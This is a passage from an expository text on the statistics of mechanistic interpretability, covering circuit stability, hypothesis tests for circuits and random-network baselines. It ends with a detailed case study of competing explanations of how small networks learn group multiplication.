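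Other kinds of instability are harder to dismiss. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran an automatic circuit search on 100 *bootstrap* datasets for each model and task, drawing each dataset at random from the original with repeats allowed. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.56, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

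Changing the search settings had even larger effects. In a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, on a task about choosing a later year, one setting gave a circuit of 28 connections that disagreed with the model on 19% of inputs. Another gave a circuit of 10 connections that disagreed on 20%. The published overlap of 0.086 means that the two circuits shared only three connections. Ranking them by error would mean choosing between almost entirely different structures based on a difference of one percentage point.

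Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They point out that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally good, because some of it may be noise that a better method would remove. Wu and colleagues have since developed a search method that, when the data change, finds circuits that overlap at least as much as the standard method's, and often more.

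But a better search method doesn't help when the model itself uses different circuits for differently worded prompts. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost nothing in common. Two teams that used different templates could therefore find different circuits and both be right about their own prompts. (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found a fairly high overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased prompts, so the size of this effect probably depends on the rewording and the task.)

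### Three tests for a circuit

A score is easier to interpret if we know what it should look like when the explanation is right. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) sets out what to expect for three properties of an ideal circuit, with a test for each. Each test starts from a *null hypothesis*, an assumption that the test rejects only if the data would be very unlikely under it. Here the null hypothesis is always that the circuit has the property, so a circuit passes if the test fails to reject it.

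**Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input:

|P(circuit scores higher) − ½| < ε.

Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.1, which allows the probability that the circuit scores higher to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. The test counts how often the circuit scores higher and calculates how likely a count that lopsided would be if the true probability were at the edge of this range. If the circuit scores higher on 30 of 100 inputs, the result is about 2.5%. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the circuit fails.

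The **independence** test checks whether a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task. If it does, the model's scores with the circuit removed should be statistically independent of the full model's scores, and this is the null hypothesis. The test measures how strongly the two sets of scores depend on each other, then shuffles one set many times to see how much dependence arises by chance. If the real dependence is unusually strong compared with the shuffled results, some relevant information lies outside the circuit.

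**Minimality.** An ideal circuit has no unnecessary connections. To estimate how much removing an unnecessary connection changes the score, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections, and measure the change. They repeat this at least a thousand times. For each connection in the original circuit, the null hypothesis is that removing it has a larger effect than at least 90% of these random removals. Some of a circuit's many connections would fail by chance, so the test divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of connections tested. The circuit fails if the test rejects the null hypothesis for even one connection.

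Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Picking "Mary" over "John" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

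The last two circuits come from GPT-2, and the others from much smaller Transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the "Mary" circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for years, with little effect on how well each matched the model. Even so, both circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

Beating random circuits is a weak test for choosing between explanations, though. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100.

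A circuit can also pass the strict tests because there was too little data. If a circuit scores higher than the model on only 2 of 10 inputs, the equivalence test gives a probability of 18% and the circuit passes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss real failures. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is slightly worse on every input fails, while one that is much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half passes.

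The test results also depend on the choice of ablation. When ablation replaced activations with those from altered prompts, removing the circuit for "Mary" or the circuit for years did more damage than removing the entire model. This odd result disappeared with zero ablation.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many places that some matched by chance, and their analysis didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

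*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, they scored about as well as autoencoders for trained models on reconstruction and on automatic ratings of how interpretable their features were.

Some of these scores are still useful. *SAEBench* (2025), which ran a similar comparison on one Pythia model, found that autoencoders for the trained network did significantly better on most metrics based on labelled data. They did only slightly better on the automatic ratings, and worse on one other metric. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the language models were trained but part of each baseline autoencoder stayed random. Fully trained autoencoders had significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, but did significantly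 better in only 21 on one practical test and 20 on the other. With three training runs per autoencoder, the comparisons may have missed some real differences.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that works with any method. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score, T. Then randomise the network B times, apply the whole method again each time, and calculate

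p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tries this on *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, with 100 randomised networks for each task:

| What the probe reads | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer is better | No layer is distinguishable |
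| Parts of speech (BERT) | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better |
| Where a place is on the map (Pythia) | Much better | The final layers are better |

Despite these results, BERT, an early language model, may still have information about whether a review is positive. Words such as "awful" already carry that information, and much of it remains after passing through random layers. Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for finding out what the network has learned to compute.

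The right kind of randomisation depends on the claim being tested. For the map task, the paper kept the numbers that represent each word and randomised only the layers after them. This control shows what the trained layers add to the information already in those numbers. Randomising everything would also have removed what the model had learned about the words.

### An explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats random-network controls as a minimum requirement. More broadly, it proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like a population's average height calculated from a sample. Researchers would then report how uncertain the estimate is and how badly even the best explanation fits, as well as any ties between explanations.

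The paper distinguishes four ways an estimate can go wrong. It can vary with the sample or the settings, every allowed explanation can fit poorly, or several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. The measured quantity also may not be the one the claim is about, as when a probe shows that information is present and someone concludes that the network uses it. More data help only with the first problem.

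The paper also answers five alternative views. To people who believe in one true algorithm, or who rely on simplicity to find it, it replies with the points about identifiability and the two copies of one bit. The other three views are:

- *Better methods will solve this without statistics.* The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are statistical remedies under other names.
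- *Descriptive statistics are enough, without causal claims.* This may be true for describing a network's outputs, but "this part carries out this step" is a claim about what would happen under an intervention.
- *Usefulness is what counts.* A method can look useful on a benchmark and still do no better than it would on a random network.

The paper gives too little credit to the argument for better methods. Wu and colleagues made circuits more stable with a better search method and traced the worst outliers to a formula. They needed repeated samples to show both results, so the two approaches are compatible. The paper sensibly exempts exploratory work from its requirements, since a researcher looking for ideas doesn't need an interval for each one.

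### Counting the candidates

Trying many explanations raises the best score even if none of them is any good. Suppose a researcher tests 20 equally good circuits, and chance shifts each score independently, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 3.7 points too high on average, an advantage that a rival team testing a single circuit doesn't have.

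The simplest remedy is to score the winning explanation again on new inputs. Another is to compare its score with the best score that chance produces in the same number of attempts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this by repeating its entire selection procedure under a null hypothesis in which the labels within each pair of inputs are interchangeable. The paper adds that beating this baseline doesn't show that the selected parts are the only ones that would work.

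### A fair comparison, with invented numbers

A comparison of two explanations can guard against most of these problems:

1. Split the inputs into two sets. Use one to find and adjust both explanations, and keep the other for a single final test.
2. Apply the same interventions and scoring rule to both explanations. Choose the ablation that fits the claim, and check whether the ranking survives a second one.
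3. In the final test, record which explanation is right on each trial, and calculate an interval for the difference.
4. Repeat the whole procedure, including any search for locations, on randomised copies of the network.

Suppose explanations X and Y each predict the model's output in the same 400 patching trials. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Y right | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|
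| X right | 316 | 28 |
| X wrong | 12 | 44 |

X is right 344 times (86%) and Y 328 times (82%). If we treated these as two separate sets of trials, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −1.1 to 9.1 points, which includes zero.

But the trials were the same, so we can compare the explanations on each one. Let d be 1 if only X is right, −1 if only Y is right, and 0 otherwise. Its average is (28 − 12) / 400 = 0.04, and its standard deviation is √(40/400 − 0.04²) ≈ 0.314. The 95% interval is

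0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.314 / √400 ≈ 0.04 ± 0.031,

or from 0.9 to 7.1 points in X's favour. Pairing makes the interval narrower because trials that are easy or hard for both explanations no longer add noise.

Now suppose that on 20 randomised copies of the network, X averages 80% and Y averages 55%, and no copy scores as high as the trained network on either explanation. Both explanations then get the smallest possible p-value, 1/21. But training raises X's score by only 6 points, compared with 27 for Y. The search for X's locations can apparently fit almost any network, so X's 4-point lead is poor evidence that it describes what this network learned.

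The interval also assumes that the 400 trials are independent. Suppose they come from 20 sentence templates with 20 trials each. X leads by nine trials on one template and by seven on another. Of the other 18 templates, X leads by one trial on six, trails by one on six, and ties on six. The average lead is still 4 points, but if we treat each template as one observation, the interval runs from about −2 to 10 points.

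So X's advantage may not extend to other templates. Testing new templates would narrow the interval, but running more trials with the same 20 would hardly do so, because most of the variation is between templates. The two templates on which X did so well are also worth examining, since the model may use a different circuit for them.

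## A dispute worked through: how networks learn group multiplication

In 2023 and 2024, two teams trained the same kind of small network on the same task and reported different mechanisms. A third team then found structure that both had missed. All three could read every weight and run every possible input, so a lack of data can't explain the disagreement.

### Composing rearrangements

Three objects start in places 1, 2 and 3. A *permutation* moves them around, and three digits describe it. For example, 231 moves whatever is in place 1 to place 2, whatever is in place 2 to place 3, and whatever is in place 3 to place 1.

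The product ab means doing b first and then a. If a = 213 and b = 132, then b leaves object 1 in place 1, and a moves it to place 2. Object 2 moves to place 3 under b, and a leaves it there. Object 3 moves to place 2 under b and then to place 1 under a. So ab = 231. Doing a first gives 312, so the order matters.

The six permutations of three objects form a *group*. Combining any two members gives a member of the group, and every member has one that undoes it. A network that learns group multiplication receives two members, a and b, scores every possible answer c, and picks the highest-scoring one. The main experiments used the 120 permutations of five objects, which give 14,400 possible input pairs.

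There are at least two ways to find ab without looking it up. One uses a *representation*, which assigns each permutation a matrix (a square table of numbers) so that composing permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Here are three of the six matrices in a representation of the permutations of three objects:

| Permutation | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| a = 213 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |
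| b = 132 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| ab = 231 | 0, −1 | 1, −1 |

Multiplying the first matrix by the second gives the third. The score for a candidate c comes from multiplying the matrix of ab by the matrix of the permutation that undoes c, then adding up the diagonal of the result from top left to bottom right. This sum, the *trace*, is 2 if c = ab and 0 or −1 for the other five candidates, so the right answer always has the highest score.

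The other way uses cosets. A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group, such as the pair 123 and 213. Composing a permutation g with each member of the subgroup, with g done last, gives a *left coset*. Since 213 only swaps the first two objects, both members of the coset send object 3 to the same place. Knowing the left coset of the answer therefore means knowing where object 3 ends up. For the subgroup of 123 and 132, it means knowing where object 1 ends up. Together the two cosets leave only one permutation:

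| | Object 1 to place 1 | Object 1 to place 2 | Object 1 to place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object 3 to place 1** | impossible | 231 | 321 |
| **Object 3 to place 2** | 132 | impossible | 312 |
| **Object 3 to place 3** | 123 | 213 | impossible |

### The case for matrix multiplication

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use representations. In their explanation, the input weights turn a and b into matrices, the hidden layer multiplies the matrices, and the output weights compute the trace for each candidate. They trained networks on seven groups, examined in detail one network trained on permutations of five objects, and offered four kinds of evidence.

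- *Scores.* Traces from just two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. One was the *sign* representation, a single number that is 1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of swaps makes up the permutation. The other was the *standard* representation, which has 4 × 4 matrices and is the five-object counterpart of the one above.
- *Weights.* The input weights could have varied in 120 independent ways but used only 17, which is 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign.
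- *Hidden layer.* Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation and seven to the sign, while two were never active. From the activations, the researchers could recover the standard matrix of ab almost exactly.
- *Ablation.* Removing the part of the hidden layer that carries this matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Random guessing gives about 4.8. Removing the parts that depend on a alone or b alone didn't change the loss.

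The third item shows only that the product matrix can be recovered from the hidden layer, not how the neurons produce it. This leaves a gap in evidence that looks strong because it covers every stage of the network and includes interventions.

### The case for cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks with the same design on permutations of five objects, and another 100 on permutations of six. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, then sets the total to zero if it is negative. Stander and colleagues plotted the two numbers and noticed that each took only a few distinct values.

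They then tried all 156 subgroups of the five-object group on every neuron, and did the same for the 1,455 subgroups of the six-object group. For over 99.2% of neurons, the numbers varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall. For the vast majority of those neurons, less than a millionth of the variation remained within the cosets.

In their explanation, a typical neuron checks whether object i ends up in place j. Let p be the place to which b sends object i, and let q be the place from which a moves things to j. Object i reaches place j exactly when p = q. The neuron assigns a number v to every place, and its total is

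v(q) − v(p).

If the object reaches the place, the total is zero and the neuron is inactive. If the neuron is active, the object must have gone elsewhere, and the output weights favour the candidates that don't send i to j. The neuron is also inactive when the total is negative, so the network needs other neurons to distinguish that case from a total of zero.

Removing every neuron that didn't fit some coset left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks, and the other two still got 98% and 99%. Neurons that responded to the same coset also had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons with different but related subgroups, such as "keeps object 1 in place" and "keeps object 2 in place", the correlation was about zero. Neurons with related subgroups often share a representation, so the matrix explanation gives no reason to expect this difference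 in correlation.

Stander and colleagues also looked for the matrices. They found no indication that the network stored or multiplied any, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They argued that the evidence for matrices was a by-product of the network's use of cosets.

### Evidence that fits both

Their argument about the scores was a good one. For three objects, the trace used to score c is one less than the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. The trace is 2 if all three objects match, 0 if one matches, and −1 if none match. (Exactly two can't match, because the third would then match too.) A network that counts shared cosets and one that computes traces would therefore produce the same pattern of scores. For five objects, the trace in the standard representation is also one less than the number of matches.

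The hidden layer is also compatible with both explanations. Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the standard neurons depends on a alone, on b alone and on ab. The same split follows from the coset mechanism if the five places have evenly spaced values, as in an example that Stander and colleagues give (4, 2, 0, −2, −4):

| Part of the activation | Measured by Chughtai and colleagues | Calculated for a coset neuron |
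|---|---|---|
| Depends on a alone | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Depends on b alone | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| Depends on ab | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Remainder | 12.1% | 10.6% |

The coset neuron subtracts one number from another and replaces negative results with zero, without multiplying any matrices. Its activation is still always zero when object i reaches place j and positive on average otherwise, so part of the activation depends on ab. With enough such neurons, a researcher can reconstruct the whole matrix of ab. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that the remainder was a side effect of multiplying matrices with simple neurons, but a coset neuron has a remainder of nearly the same size.

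The experiments in favour of cosets had a similar weakness. Stander and colleagues made some changes to their networks that should matter if the coset explanation is right, and others that shouldn't. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, a third team (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so cosets can't explain how these networks work.

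| Change to the network | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of a's numbers only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute values instead of setting negatives to zero | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

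Each change had an effect in the same direction in both columns. Stander and colleagues had been especially impressed that taking absolute values lowered the loss, which they thought the matrix explanation couldn't predict, but this also happened in the modular network. The results are consistent with the networks using cosets, but they would have been the same if the networks had used something else.

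### The structure both teams had missed

Wu and colleagues accepted both sets of observations about individual neurons, but neither explanation specified how the neurons work together. The matrix explanation treated the hidden layer as a black box that multiplies. The coset explanation didn't specify which values of v a neuron should use or exactly what its output weights should be, and it omitted a constant that the networks add to each score.

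Nine neurons are enough to show what was missing. For permutations of three objects, build one neuron for each combination of an object i and a place j, and let all nine use the same values: v = −1 for place 1, 0 for place 2 and 1 for place 3. Each neuron subtracts its activation from the score of every candidate that sends its object to its place. On the input a = 213, b = 132, the activations are:

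| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object 1** | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Object 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Object 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right answer, 231, uses the entries for object 1 in place 2, object 2 in place 3 and object 3 in place 1. These entries are all 0, so it scores 0. The entries for the candidate 123 are 1, 0 and 1, so it scores −2. The other four candidates score −1 or −2.

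This works on every input. The right answer has p = q for each object, so its three neurons output zero. For a wrong answer, at least one total isn't zero. The three totals add up to zero, because p and q each take every place once, so at least one total is positive, and that neuron lowers that answer's score.

The argument depends on all nine neurons sharing the same v. Suppose the neuron for object 1 and place 2 uses 1, 0 and −1 instead. Its total is still zero exactly when object 1 reaches place 2, as the coset explanation requires. But if neither a nor b moves anything, the neuron now outputs zero when it should rule out 213, so that candidate ties with the right answer. The network can therefore fail even though every neuron fits the coset explanation.

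Wu and colleagues found this kind of coordination in trained networks. In general form, with ρ for the representation, the neurons belonging to it contribute

score(c) = −Σ sᵀρ(c)t × max(0, sᵀρ(a)v − vᵀρ(b)t).

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors s and t from what Wu and colleagues call a *ρ-set*, a finite set of vectors that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. For three objects, it can be the corners of an equilateral triangle, and for five objects, five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. In the nine-neuron network, s picks out the place, t picks out the object, and v holds the three shared values. (The sign representation has a shorter circuit of its own.)

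The formula shows how the earlier explanations are related. Each input number, such as sᵀρ(a)v, comes from a representation matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues noticed. It is also constant on cosets, because many permutations have the same effect on s. No neuron holds a whole matrix, so Stander and colleagues couldn't find one.

The absolute-value result arises because the totals for any candidate add up to zero, so the positive totals and the negative totals have sums of equal size. Counting both doubles the gap between the right answer and its rivals, which lowers the loss of a network that is already right.

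### What the proofs could guarantee

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning them into compact proofs. Their verifier builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly. It then counts the inputs for which the right answer's margin in that network exceeds the largest possible deviation of the real network's scores from the idealised ones.

Under the formula, changing the inputs only reassigns the same scores to different candidates. In the nine-neuron network, the six scores are always 0, −1, −1, −2, −2 and −2 in some order, so checking the margin on one input is enough for all 36.

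Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% for every network | same growth with group size as ρ-sets |

They got no useful guarantee from the matrix explanation on its own either. Since it doesn't describe how the hidden layer multiplies, it offers no obvious way to shorten that part of the calculation.

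The ρ-set proof's guarantees averaged 50.4%, with at least 95% accuracy guaranteed for 45 of the networks and close to zero for about as many others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks don't follow the formula. In some, the neurons don't share one v, and in others, some pairs of vectors have no neuron. Among the 55 networks without either problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

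That last figure is generous, since the researchers looked for defects after the proofs had failed. But networks whose neurons didn't share one v also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that they had learned a worse solution. All 100 networks showed the properties that the first two teams had reported, so the proofs revealed a difference between networks that the earlier evidence had not.

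The coset explanation's 0% is weaker evidence against it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they built its verifier. Gross, who led the original work on compact proofs, also helped to write the ρ-set explanation, so the two explanations may not have received equal effort. Still, the nine-neuron example shows that the coset explanation is incomplete too, not just the proof. The facts about cosets can hold in a network that gets answers wrong, so any verifier also needs information about coordination that those facts don't provide.

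The published version, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), has a more cautious title and calls the result a step towards unifying the earlier explanations. That description is fair, because the explanation holds for only about half of the networks.

### Which criterion settled what

Comparing final answers couldn't separate the explanations, because matrix multiplication, cosets and ρ-sets each give the right answer on all 14,400 inputs. Comparing the full pattern of scores didn't help much either, because traces and shared cosets give the same pattern.

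Researchers couldn't try new inputs either, since the inputs are finite and the networks already get essentially all of them right. They could still use the explanations to predict results for other groups and training runs. For groups of prime size, the coset explanation as first stated gives no predictions, while the matrix explanation applies unchanged. This favours representations, though it doesn't show that the hidden layer multiplies them.

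The ρ-set explanation's best prediction is about which representations networks learn most often. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks and were puzzled that the standard representation appeared much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it takes at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set matches the ranking by how often networks learn them. The training results were already public, so this is less impressive than a forecast would have been, but neither earlier explanation had accounted for them.

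Checks on individual steps did most to settle the dispute. The matrix explanation doesn't predict that a neuron's numbers are constant on cosets, and the coset explanation doesn't predict that each neuron uses only one representation, because a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several. Wu and colleagues proved that a function on the group has both properties exactly when it has the ρ-set form. Each team had found half of the description of a neuron's input, and each half was evidence that the other team's explanation was incomplete.

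A check could help only if the explanations predicted different results for it. Recovering the matrix of ab didn't distinguish them, and neither did most of the interventions. Looking at the numbers inside each neuron and comparing them across neurons did distinguish them. An interchange intervention on the recovered matrix would probably have led to the same mistake as the original analysis, since a coset network also carries that matrix.

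Saying that the hidden layer multiplies matrices is therefore an acceptable description of what the layer achieves, but it is wrong about how the layer achieves it. The coset explanation is closer to what each neuron does, but it leaves out the coordination between neurons that makes the answers correct.

Simplicity favours the ρ-set explanation, provided that the explanation has to determine the weights. Consider an idealised circuit of 25 neurons for the standard representation of five objects. Each neuron has a number for every possible a, b and c, or 360 in all. The table shows how many numbers one has to supply once an explanation has done its part:

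| Explanation | Numbers still needed for 25 neurons |
|---|---|
| None | 9,000 |
| Representations | 1,200 |
| Cosets | 250, plus up to 3,000 output weights |
| ρ-sets | 5 |

The representation row allows three 4 × 4 matrices per neuron, and the coset row allows five values for each input. The ρ-set row has four numbers for v and one for the overall scale. These counts assume a perfect fit and leave out the labels for the subgroup, representation or vectors each neuron uses. For the networks that don't follow the formula, listing the exceptions could lengthen the description more than the formula shortens it.

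If the explanation only has to produce the right answers, the ranking changes, because few explanations are shorter than "multiply the matrices and take the trace". The researchers had to decide how much of the network an explanation should cover before they could use simplicity to choose between explanations.

### Later tests

Researchers have since found versions of both ideas in other groups. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extended the coset explanation to addition by introducing *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers on which a neuron responds almost as it would on a true coset. The network combines several of them, much as the Chinese remainder theorem recovers a number from its remainders. The extension covers groups of prime size, but also makes the explanation more flexible and therefore easier to fit to a network.

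The rotations and reflections of a regular polygon form a *dihedral group*. McCracken, Wei and colleagues, in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, found that neurons in networks trained on these groups also concentrate on cosets and approximate cosets. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* reports the same general algorithm in Transformers, where single neurons respond to cosets, groups of neurons each solve part of the problem, and the output scores combine the parts. So the coset pattern appears beyond permutations and in more than one type of network.

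The representation side now has a theorem. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks that square each neuron's summed input and are trained on every pair of inputs. They proved that, under an idealised form of training, each neuron almost surely ends up using a single representation (together with its mirror image, if the matrices contain complex numbers). The neuron's input and output weights also line up much as Wu and colleagues had observed. This explains why representations appear so reliably, but the theorem doesn't require the neurons to be constant on cosets.

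A small individual project in 2026 tried to test the two original explanations against each other. It trained networks on a dihedral group and a dicyclic group, each with 104 members. The groups have identical tables of traces but different subgroups, so an analysis based only on traces can't tell them apart. A simple classifier could often read from the network's activations which coset the answer was in, but on average it did no better than one that used only the representations the network had learned.

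This result counts against the idea that the network stores coset information separately from its representations, but not against ρ-sets, in which the coset information comes from the representation. The project also tested only *normal* subgroups, whose left and right cosets are the same. The neurons that Stander and colleagues described for permutations mostly use subgroups that aren't normal.

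The same project measured how much of the output scores depends on full matrices rather than traces alone. With 27 matched pairs of training runs, the difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = 0.25) and was reported as a real null result. With 105 pairs, the difference was clear (p = 0.0019) but in the opposite direction to the prediction, and neither explanation accounts for this yet.
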